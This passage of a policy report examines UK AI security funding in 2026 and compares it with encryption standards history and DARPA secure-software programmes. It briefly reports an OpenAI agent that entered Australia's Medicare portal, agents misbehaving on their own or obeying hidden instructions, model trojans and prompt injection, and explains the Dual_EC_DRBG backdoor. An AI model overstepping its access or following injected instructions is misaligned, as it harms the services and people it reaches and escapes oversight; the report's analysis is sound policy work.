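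However, companies can report only the incidents they notice. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that mandatory reporting would have little effect unless companies also monitored agents as they ran. She pointed to the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, an incident that took months to detect and disclose. Her employer sells monitoring products and would benefit from such a rule, but the Australian case supports her argument. She also wanted to know which organisations the reporting duty would cover and how the government would define an incident.

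The NCSC and AISI are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which the Cabinet Office expects could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. This work would cover agents that misbehave on their own as well as agents that an attacker has deceived. Either way, someone has to stop the agent and cut off its access, so the initial response might be the same. The repair would differ, because retraining an agent won't help if the attacker can still send it hidden instructions.

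The most developed of the October measures uses AI to defend government systems. Two pilots had helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities, and ministers promised to extend the pilots. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, asked whether the pledges went far enough. The pledges contained no new research programme, budget or deadline for machine learning security.

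### What the October package pays for

Twelve days later the government announced new funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four items totalling £415 million under the heading "AI Security". EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds six other items worth £206 million, for a total of £621 million. The government did not publish that total. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) rounds it to £600 million and describes the package as "largely geared" towards health and security threats from AI.

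The table divides the biosecurity item into its two parts and classifies each line by its main purpose.

| Item | £ million | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | Use of AI for defence |
| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | 65 | Defence against AI-enabled threats |
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Defence against AI-enabled threats, with some machine learning security |
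| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Use of AI for defence |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Use of AI for defence |
| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 | None of the three |
| Sovereign AI research and procurement | 60 | None of the three |
| Local AI partnerships | 30 | None of the three |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 | None of the three |
| Chip design academy | 18 | None of the three |
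| Prize for AI in public services | 15 | None of the three |

Three of these projects are easy to classify because each will use AI as a tool. The Cyber Shield will use AI agents to improve the country's cyber defences, and the vulnerability centre will use AI tools to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to detect outbreaks early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

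The £65 million for surveillance and countermeasures fits only loosely under the Treasury's heading of defence against AI-enabled threats. It would help against a pathogen designed with AI, but equally against a natural one, and a health department might have paid for it without mentioning AI.

AISI's £120 million is for testing new systems, research and technical standards. The Treasury doesn't divide it between studying what people could do with a model and studying how people could attack one. The table puts the whole sum under the institute's larger purpose, which gives these shares:

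| Purpose | £ million | Share of £621 million | Share of the four "AI Security" items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI for defence | 230 | 37% | 55% |
| Defence against AI-enabled threats | 185 | 30% | 45% |
| Machine learning security | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| None of the three | 206 | 33% | not applicable |

The figure of zero is too low, because AISI does some research on attacks against models. If that research received a quarter of the new money, machine learning security would get £30 million, or about 5 per cent of the package. If it received all the new money, the share would be 19 per cent. Under any reasonable division, more of the package goes to using AI for defence than to protecting models from attack.

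These figures leave out two smaller commitments. The Treasury plans to spend £10 million a year on studying how AI affects jobs, and Reuters lists an unspecified sum for the NCSC to expand in Manchester. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new centre will train government specialists in AI and cyber security, so some of the NCSC money may pay for skills in machine learning security.

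One third of the package falls outside all three categories and is mainly industrial policy. The Sovereign AI Fund, for example, will invest in British robotics and manufacturing companies. The procurement money probably has a similar purpose, since HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) had offered start-ups government work in August.

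The Treasury justifies the security items by arguing that Britain will benefit economically from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". This argument concerns attacks on infrastructure, often carried out with AI, whereas the American agencies that funded GARD and TrojAI worried more about infrastructure that depends on a flawed model. Recent events explain much of the British emphasis. Stan describes how flaws in ordinary web software, called PHP2Shell, had taken government websites across Europe offline the week before, and protecting models would not have kept those sites running.

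The package will also create more models to protect. The Treasury wants to prepare a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try new products under a regulator's supervision, so that they can deploy AI security agents across critical national infrastructure. Stan notes that the Treasury did not say when the agents would be deployed or how far they would act without human oversight. The Shield's £25 million challenge fund could pay for research on protecting these agents, but the Treasury describes it only as support for British AI and cyber security innovators.

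The chancellor, John Healey, announced more money in the Budget on 28 October. Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that £40 million would go to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and £24 million to cyber security in places such as hospitals and schools. These bring the itemised total to £685 million, and Koopman put the whole package at more than £700 million. The new unit is the closest British equivalent to the American work on control incidents. Its purpose is closest to defence against AI-enabled threats, although the threat may be an agent that nobody directed to do harm. Machine learning security still had no budget line of its own, and even if all of AISI's money were counted towards it, that would now be less than 18 per cent of the itemised total.

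AISI's advice to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, also covered loss of control. On 30 November he read MPs part of a letter from the institute about companies using AI to build their next models, and evidence that this was speeding up development. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records the exchange, in which Byrne, an MP, asked about both AI-enabled attacks and systems advancing faster than anyone can keep them safe.

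### Domestic capability and borrowed models

Narayan said in the Treasury's announcement that "we cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." He argued that backing British science, chips and AI companies would strengthen national security and create skilled jobs. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* describes an earlier £1.1 billion plan as part of a move towards national control over critical digital resources.

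The government had recent evidence for this argument. According to Muncaster, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models. Britain had expert staff and a budget throughout, but the staff could not examine the newest systems during the block. AISI had resumed testing by October, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The package does little to end this dependence. The two Sovereign AI items and the chip academy come to £138 million, or 22 per cent of the £621 million. Reuters compares the whole package, worth about $800 million, with Anthropic's operating expenses of more than $12 billion in the previous year, which is more than $1 billion a month. Money on this scale can support specialised companies and chip designers, but not a British competitor to the largest models.

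Two American companies account for up to two-thirds of the new biosecurity laboratory's advertised £300 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. None of this is cash, as Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Credits are worth less than cash to the laboratory, because it can't use them to pay biologists or buy a competitor's model. They may also cost the supplier much less than their stated value. If a company spends 40p on computing for every £1 it charges customers, £100 million of credits costs it £40 million. Once the laboratory has built its disease detection around one company's models, they may be expensive to replace when the credits run out.

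Critics also worry about the government's independence as a tester and regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI policy, has argued since 2024 that voluntary access gives companies too much control over what AISI can examine. Credits add a second source of pressure, because a government might hesitate to restrict a model if its own laboratory needed the supplier's goodwill. It should help that the biosecurity laboratory will be an independent non-profit, separate from AISI, but ministers would still be responsible for policy towards companies that support a project they announced.

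The short-term case for accepting the credits is strong, since the laboratory needs the most capable models and no British company sells an equivalent. The laboratory will also work with Google DeepMind and with Basecamp Research, a London company that builds AI models for biology, so it won't depend on a single supplier. The government could reduce the remaining risk at modest cost by keeping the laboratory's data in a form that other models can use and regularly checking how well the laboratory's methods work without OpenAI or Anthropic. For AISI, a legal right to test models before their release in Britain would be more useful than further credits, though Washington could still prevent an American company from sharing a model.

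## Comparison with public research on encryption standards

Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, described its openness to outside attack as "taking a page from cryptography", as MeriTalk reported. Cryptographers have worked for about fifty years with a government sponsor, the NSA, that both protects and breaks codes. They developed their open methods partly through disputes with the agency, and those disputes resumed in late 2026.

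### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, asked for a cipher to protect unclassified data. IBM offered one, and the bureau asked the NSA to evaluate it. The result, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), became official in 1977.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) had a 56-bit key, although an earlier IBM cipher had used 128 bits. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, values. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. A Senate committee found in 1978 that the NSA had convinced IBM that the short key was enough. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days.

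Critics also suspected the NSA of hiding a weakness in the cipher's substitution tables, because IBM kept its reasons for choosing them secret. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which studies how small changes to a message affect its encrypted form. Because of these tables, DES resisted the method much better than similar ciphers did. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM disclosed that the designers had known about the method twenty years earlier and had kept quiet at the NSA's request.

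The NSA had therefore helped to protect DES against a clever attack while favouring a key short enough for a well-funded attacker to find by brute force. One would expect this from an agency that wanted to keep everyone except itself out of American data, but it doesn't prove that motive. Outsiders could see immediately that the key was short, but it took them more than a decade to learn that the tables were sound.

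### The 1980 dispute over grants

In August 1980 Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, learned that the NSF would not pay for part of his proposed research because the NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman objected, fearing that an intelligence agency might restrict what he could publish. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, argued that open publication could damage national security by exposing American codes or helping other countries improve theirs.

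The NSF eventually funded Adleman's work, and both the NSF and the NSA remained free to support cryptography. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials proposed that researchers voluntarily show the NSA their papers before publication. Academic cryptographers therefore still had a sponsor with no interest in reading other people's messages, and those who later publicly attacked government standards did not need the NSA's money or approval.

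### An open contest and a suspected backdoor

NIST chose the successor to DES in public. In 1997 it invited people from any country to submit a cipher, required designers to explain their choices, and insisted that the winner be free to use. It received 21 submissions, accepted 15 as complete, and named five finalists in 1999. Cryptographers found an attack on one entry, Deutsche Telekom's Magenta, at the conference where the company presented it. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and in 2001 the cipher became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The NSA approved AES for classified information in 2003, which is good evidence that the agency considered the cipher sound.

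NIST was much less careful with Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that it standardised in 2006. The NSA had developed it and supplied its constants. Those constants are two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together by a fixed rule. The generator holds a secret number s. In each round it outputs most of the digits of one coordinate of sQ, which is Q added to itself s times, and it takes its next secret number from sP. Somebody who chose the constants so that P = eQ, and who remembered e, could use the fact that

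e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP.

The output reveals all but 16 bits of the coordinate of sQ, so someone who knows e can try the 65,536 possibilities, multiply each resulting point by e, and find the next secret number. This calculation is infeasible without e. With the secret number, that person can compute every later output and any encryption keys the user makes from those outputs.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. They could show that a backdoor was possible, but not that anybody had kept e. NIST kept the generator in its standard. In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted a backdoor. NIST then advised against using the generator and removed it the following year. In 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed unauthorised changes to its firewall software, and researchers found that an intruder had replaced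 Q with a different point, apparently to create its own backdoor.

### The post-quantum contest

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, which together protect most internet traffic. According to NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, NIST started looking for replacements in 2016. It wanted schemes for establishing a shared secret key between two computers and for making digital signatures.

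Each team submitted a full specification, working code and an estimate of what the best known attacks would cost. NIST posted the submissions online, and anyone could attack them and announce the result on a public mailing list. Rival designers had reason to do so, since eliminating another scheme improved their own chances. NIST offered no prize money, so the work depended on the entrants' employers and ordinary research grants. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists six public conferences between April 2018 and September 2025.

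| Date | Stage | Number of schemes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Submitted | 82 |
| December 2017 | Accepted as complete | 69 |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round | 15 (7 finalists and 8 alternates) |
| July 2022 | Chosen for standards | 4, with 4 others kept for further study |
| August 2024 | Published as standards | 3 |

Two of the schemes that got furthest failed in 2022. Rainbow, a signature scheme, was one of the seven finalists. In February Ward Beullens of IBM showed how to recover a secret key for its smallest version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. SIKE, a scheme for establishing keys, was among the four that NIST kept for further study on 5 July. By the end of that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium had used a 1997 theorem in pure mathematics to break its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core,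 and had posted the attack.

Both schemes had survived more than four years of public review. Their failure is evidence that the contest worked, since the attacks came before NIST had made either scheme a standard, but the timing was partly luck. The failures also show the limits of security proofs in cryptography. A typical proof shows that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve some mathematical problem, which gives little assurance if the problem turns out to be easy, as SIKE's did.

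NIST (2024) published the first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM establishes keys, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures. "ML" stands for "module lattice", not machine learning. Both ML schemes rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies on different mathematics, so it gives users a fallback if someone finds a practical way to solve the lattice problems.

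On 22 June 2026, President Trump signed two orders on quantum technology, one of them intended to protect existing infrastructure (Kelley, 2026, *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future*). Agencies have until 2035 to finish replacing their old encryption. For their most valuable and sensitive systems, the deadlines are 2030 for establishing keys and 2031 for signatures (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

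### Two published attacks in 2026

NIST had meanwhile opened another contest for more signature schemes, and HAWK was one of the candidates. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced on 28 July that researchers using the company's Mythos Preview model had found a better attack on HAWK. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking a small version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, which ordinary computers can perform. For HAWK-512, a full-size version, it reduced the estimate from 2¹⁵⁰ basic operations to 2¹⁰⁸, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

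NIST's lowest security category requires an attack to take at least as much computation as searching for a 128-bit AES key, or about 2¹⁴³ operations. The attack on HAWK-512 takes about 2¹⁰⁸, which falls short of that requirement by a factor of 2³⁵, or 34 billion. A machine that performed a billion billion operations a second would still need about ten million years to complete it. The newsletter qtonicquantum reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the announcement. Anthropic had told them about the attack in June, so they had had weeks to check the mathematics.

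In November Anthropic published four papers on lattices that concerned encryption standards already in use. One describes a quantum attack on some problems about "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption faster. The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n raised to a multiple of log n for a lattice with components of size n. Suppose one attack takes 2ⁿ steps and another takes n^(log₂ n). Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the first from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² steps, but the second only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. Larger components therefore add much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

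The real attack needs far more operations than this simplified formula suggests. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need far fewer operations, though still too many to be practical. The new attack's advantage appears as n grows, but stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA add components and keep n at 256. The panel still expected somebody to improve the attack soon, and didn't know whether that would make it a threat to the standards.

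Anthropic showed the results to members of the panel on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and the panel published its assessment on the same day as the papers. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, use the highest security level they could support, and combine schemes that rely on different mathematics. It also asked NIST to standardise more kinds of scheme, even if they are less efficient. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that about 70 per cent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large internet company, already uses ML-KEM. This traffic usually uses an older method as well, so an attacker generally has to break both.

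Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations that already used the new standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a hurried change was more dangerous than the attack. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It also told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to the standards. Within three days of publication, users could compare the papers, an independent assessment and the official position.

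The panel also asked AI companies to publish which attacks they had tried and which systems had withstood them. Failed attacks are useful evidence if readers know how much effort went into them. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) was somewhat reassured about ML-KEM and ML-DSA because the companies had looked for flaws and found nothing worse.

### The weaknesses that nobody has described

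The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office warned on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used cryptography. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's new standards. The companies are withholding their methods, and neither they nor the agencies have named the affected algorithms.

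Outside experts had to guess which encryption methods were weak. NSA guidance told the operators of classified and military networks to remove several unapproved methods but suggested that larger versions of some established ones, such as 3,072-bit RSA, could serve as a stopgap. Valsorda inferred from this that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many websites use, are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) points out that NIST's statement of confidence seems to concern only the published lattice work. He worries that frightened organisations will replace their encryption without proper planning and cause outages.

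There is good reason to withhold a working attack on encryption that banks and websites still use, because they can't replace it in a week. Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to justify. An attacker gains a little from knowing where to look, but users need the names to decide which systems to replace first, and anyone can already read Valsorda's inference. Software companies commonly handle this problem by agreeing on a publication date, but nobody has announced one here.

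NIST's plans are also changing quickly. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's approach to retiring the old algorithms. Six weeks later, according to Soghoian, NIST promised a faster timetable.

### A precise definition of a break

A cryptographer who proposes a scheme states what an attacker may do, what counts as success, and how much work success should take. HAWK's designers could withdraw it within a day partly because 2¹⁰⁸ was clearly less work than 2¹⁴³. Such definitions settle most disputes about the mathematics, although careless programming or a stolen key can still defeat a sound scheme.

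Machine learning researchers can precisely define a small change to an image, but they have no formula for what counts as a stop sign, so they usually have to score a model against labels that people have assigned. They also accept results that would be worthless in cryptography, such as a defence that still leaves a model misclassifying about a quarter of attacked images.

Extra protection is also easier to add to encryption than to machine learning. Adding one bit to a good cipher's key doubles the work of a brute-force search but barely slows encryption for the user, so a designer can easily leave a large margin of safety. Machine learning has no comparable way to create such a margin. Adversarial training requires a lot of computation, and many attacks still succeed against the models it produces.

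Machine learning researchers could copy cryptographers' practice of making claims that outsiders can refute. For example, the designers of a pedestrian detector could claim that no patch covering less than 2 per cent of a picture will make it miss more than one pedestrian in 100 in a specified collection of street scenes. They would publish the model and the test, and anyone could disprove the claim by producing patches within that size limit that caused more misses. GARD's tools already make such tests easier to repeat, but the programme's ban on inventing attacks excluded the most useful part of cryptographers' practice, in which rival teams earn credit by breaking one another's work. TrojAI's leaderboard let outsiders compete to detect trojans, but the programme's own testers had planted them.

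### One replaceable component

An encryption scheme does a small, well-defined job. If one way of establishing keys fails, engineers can substitute another, and two computers will still end up with the same secret key. The messages may be longer or the calculation slower, but the user should notice little else. In *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025), NIST calls the ability to make such changes "crypto agility". Replacing an algorithm still takes a great deal of work, as the 2035 deadline indicates, because old algorithms are built into hardware and software that nobody has fully listed.

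Replacing a machine learning model is harder than replacing an encryption algorithm because the new model will give different answers on some inputs, including inputs unrelated to the flaw being fixed. A utility that replaced a model with a suspected trojan would have to test the whole system again. Cryptographers can also concentrate their attacks on a few schemes because everybody needs the same ones. No single model is best for road signs, bank fraud and power grids, so a contest to choose a national standard model would make little sense.

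The components around a model are more suitable for standards. Engineers could agree on standard ways to sign model files, record where training data came from, connect a model to a testing tool, and switch to a fallback when the model fails. A signature would show that nobody had altered the file since the supplier signed it, but it couldn't reveal a trojan inserted earlier.

### A standard that buyers must adopt

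American agencies generally have to use NIST's encryption standards, and companies that sell to them must have their products tested by approved laboratories. This gives designers a reason to enter NIST's contests and attackers a prominent target. It also gives research results a direct route into use, which GARD and TrojAI lacked.

An obligation to buy tested products achieves little without enough staff to test them in time. In CyberScoop's report on cuts at NIST, an official said that the agency had made progress on testing "in spite of" losing people, and that the queue would be much shorter if they had stayed.

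A compulsory standard also spreads its own flaws. Vendors that might never have used Dual_EC_DRBG otherwise put it in their products, partly because NIST had approved it. Requiring agencies to buy a particular defence for machine learning would be even riskier, since new attacks have defeated many published defences. It would be safer for the government to require a test in which a red team can adapt its attack to the product.

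### A funder that also wants to attack

An agency that breaks codes can be good at judging how secure they are. The NSA's knowledge of codebreaking probably helped make DES resistant to an attack that academics published sixteen years later. Soghoian, a critic of the NSA, considers it the most useful public source of technical information about the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026.

But the same agency gains from any weakness that its targets don't know about. With DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the NSA's advice was helpful or harmful, because the NSA did not fully explain it. In 2014, an advisory committee told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, so the two agencies are not fully independent of each other.

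The NSA has since sought more control over research it doesn't fund. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on cryptography at the agency's request. The NSA is also considering requiring security clearances for people who do such sensitive work and giving itself a "first look" at significant findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. Soghoian replied that foreign companies would do the research instead. One source said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

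A temporary delay before publication can protect users. Giving the NSA the findings first adds a risk, because the agency could use a flaw for spying before anyone had repaired it, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. The government could reduce this risk by sending NIST the findings at the same time, and by giving a group of outside cryptographers access to them and permission to say which systems need attention.

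Machine learning security has the same conflict. The NSA runs the government's centre for AI security, and DARPA told SABER's bidders that attacks on enemy drones were within the programme's scope. An intelligence agency that can detect trojans in its own models might also want to plant them in someone else's. That is a reason for an agency with no interest in attacking to fund some of the same work, as the NSF did for Adleman, though it doesn't make the intelligence agency's research wrong.

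Cryptographers also reduce the need for trust by choosing constants in a way that anyone can check, such as deriving them from the digits of π. Training with random numbers from a public source would be a similar precaution against the second backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described, if the customer could confirm that the company had used those numbers.

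## Comparison with DARPA's research on secure software

DARPA has also funded research on protecting ordinary software for more than a decade, using programme managers, phases and red teams much as it did for machine learning. In one programme, researchers proved mathematically that parts of a vehicle's software were free of certain kinds of flaws. In two prize contests, teams built systems that found and repaired flaws without human help.

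### A proof about a program

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) began in 2012 and ended with a helicopter flight in 2017. Its teams used formal methods, mathematical techniques for showing that a program meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must do.

The specification for a program that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, has three conditions: the result is at least a, it is at least b, and it equals one of them. For 32-bit numbers there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, and a computer that tested a billion pairs a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. A proof needs only two cases. If a ≥ b, the program returns a, which meets all three conditions. Otherwise it returns b, which also meets them. But the proof shows only that the program meets its specification, and the specification may leave something out. Without the third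 condition, a program that always returned the largest 32-bit number would also pass.

HACMS relied on seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls what every other program may do). Klein, Andronick and colleagues, who developed seL4 at Data61, an Australian research organisation, describe it in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. They proved that seL4's 10,000 lines of C code never do anything its specification doesn't predict, and that a program running on seL4 can't alter another program's data unless the system's access policy allows it. Engineers can therefore run software they don't trust next to software that must not fail.

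These proofs assume that the hardware behaves as described, and they don't cover secrets that leak through the timing of operations. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how testers found bugs even in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. The bugs were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in the description of the hardware. The testers found no errors in the part that the proof did cover, after six years of processor time.

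### The helicopter test

Under the HACMS threat model, an attacker had all the source code and design documents but no physical access to the vehicle. According to Fisher and her co-authors, who managed the programme, a red team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles, found serious weaknesses in all of them, and could take over a small quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, and the red team failed to break in during another six weeks of trying.

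For the next, harder test, the researchers divided the quadcopter's mission computer into two compartments, which seL4 kept apart. One held the critical software, including the link to the ground station. The other ran Linux and an unverified camera program. Boeing's engineers did much the same for the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. DARPA gave the red team full administrator control of the Linux compartment, as if it had already broken in. The team could wreck the camera program, but after six weeks it could not escape from the compartment or disrupt the flight.

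In February 2017, the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The pilot never touched the controls. Klein and colleagues note that in 2013 the red team could have crashed the same model of helicopter or sent it anywhere. Boeing's engineers did most of the rebuilding, although they were not proof specialists.

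The HACMS red team's failure is better evidence of security than most of GARD's scores, though it doesn't show that the system is secure. The attackers knew the defence in full and could invent new attacks, and a proof showed why they failed.

### Twenty-two years of work and few buyers

Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 took 22 person-years: two to design and write it, 11 to prove it correct, and nine to improve the proof tools. The proof runs to about 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of code. If effort grew only in proportion to size, proving a million lines of similar code would take 1,100 person-years. Few people could do the work; a 2006 study had counted fewer than 5,000 experts worldwide. HACMS researchers therefore proved only the parts that protected everything else.

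The programme's managers hoped that military buyers would demand proofs, and that contractors would learn to produce them and then use the same skills on civilian products such as pacemakers. This had not happened on any scale by February 2025, when DARPA held a demonstration day to persuade Pentagon managers to use its tools. Albon (2025) reported in *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* that some tools had reached military programmes but adoption was limited. Kathleen Fisher, who by then ran DARPA's information office, blamed "learned helplessness" among officials who assumed that software would always have security flaws and paid billions to fix them after attacks. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* lists ten related programmes, including one that translates old C code into a safer language, and still says that "broad adoption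 is needed".

Helplessness is probably only part of the explanation. Fisher and her co-authors pointed out in 2017 that society rarely makes software companies pay for the damage their bugs cause, which gives a contractor little reason to spend years on a proof.

### Proofs written by Claude

Formal proofs have since become much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

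The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that tests open-source software by "fuzzing", which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Each library has small test programs for fuzzing. Fuzzing tries only some of the possible inputs, whereas Claude's proofs cover all of them up to a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limit as 64 megabytes and adds that the guarantees assume a mathematical model of one type of chip and of Linux.

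AI suits this work because a separate program checks every proof. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that when a language model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). That is nearly 1.5 million lines per library, about three times the length of the seL4 proof.

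But the longer proofs establish less. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. Claude's proofs show that the test programs don't crash or misuse memory, so a library could pass even if it turned every photograph upside down. Anthropic and Theorem could cover 123 libraries partly because "does not crash" means nearly the same thing for all of them, so nobody had to write a full description of each.

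Even so, the project contradicts some of the advice from HACMS. Fisher and her co-authors recommended writing code and proof together because proving things about existing code was too difficult. Claude worked on existing libraries, though it had to repair some of them first.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The first of DARPA's two contests in automated repair ended in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. More than 100 teams had entered, and seven reached the final, where their machines competed for nearly twelve hours without human help and attacked one another. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* says that machines earned points for protecting their own computers, finding weaknesses and keeping their software working. The top three teams won $2 million, $1 million and $750,000.

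The winner was Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure. DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem would be the first machine to enter a leading hacking tournament for human teams. But the contest's software ran on an operating system that existed only for the contest, so the machines would have needed adapting before they could repair programs that people used.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source programs. DARPA ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the government's health research agency, and the prizes totaled $30.5 million, according to Woeste's *Hack to the Future*. DARPA (2024) announced that seven of the 42 teams in the 2024 semifinal each won $2 million and a place in the final.

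The contest paid teams to protect infrastructure software with AI, but not to protect the AI itself. For example, the scoring gave no points for resisting a prompt injection hidden in a source code comment.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in detail in *SoK*. Many of these researchers worked on the winning system, and others helped run the contest. Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for language models, and its system ran unaided for about 143 hours. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them written by hand so that the models could not have seen them in training.

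| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A repair that works | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on another tool's report of a flaw | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle that links these for one flaw | −7 to 7 |

Every submission except a bundle lost up to half its value as the deadline approached. Wrong submissions also reduced a team's score on a task. A team that was right half the time lost 6 per cent, and one that was right 40 per cent of the time lost 13 per cent. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions, so the penalty is tiny when most submissions are correct and grows quickly as accuracy falls. Without it, Theori, an American and South Korean team, would have finished second and won $1.5 million more.

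The teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal they had found 37 per cent and repaired 25 per cent. Team Atlanta won $4 million, and Trail of Bits, a New York security company, won $3 million.

Some of the planted flaws were not difficult to find. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of them with ordinary fuzzing, and concluded that reliability explained most of the gap between the teams. Several systems broke down during the final, some apparently because one large program filled their disks.

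The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, and Woeste reports that engineers eventually reproduced 27, though some of these weren't security problems.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but this figure seems to leave out most of the expense. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines it as the cost per success, such as one triggering input or one repair, and gives total spending in the final as $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. The published scores imply between about 390 and 690 successes, so total spending was $520 to $920 per success, and language model spending alone was $120 to $210. Because $152 falls within the second range, DARPA's figure probably excludes cloud computing. Total spending in the final was about $8,300 for each of the 43 repaired flaws, partly because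 seven teams were working on the same flaws. None of these figures includes the cost of building the systems.

### What happened to the released tools

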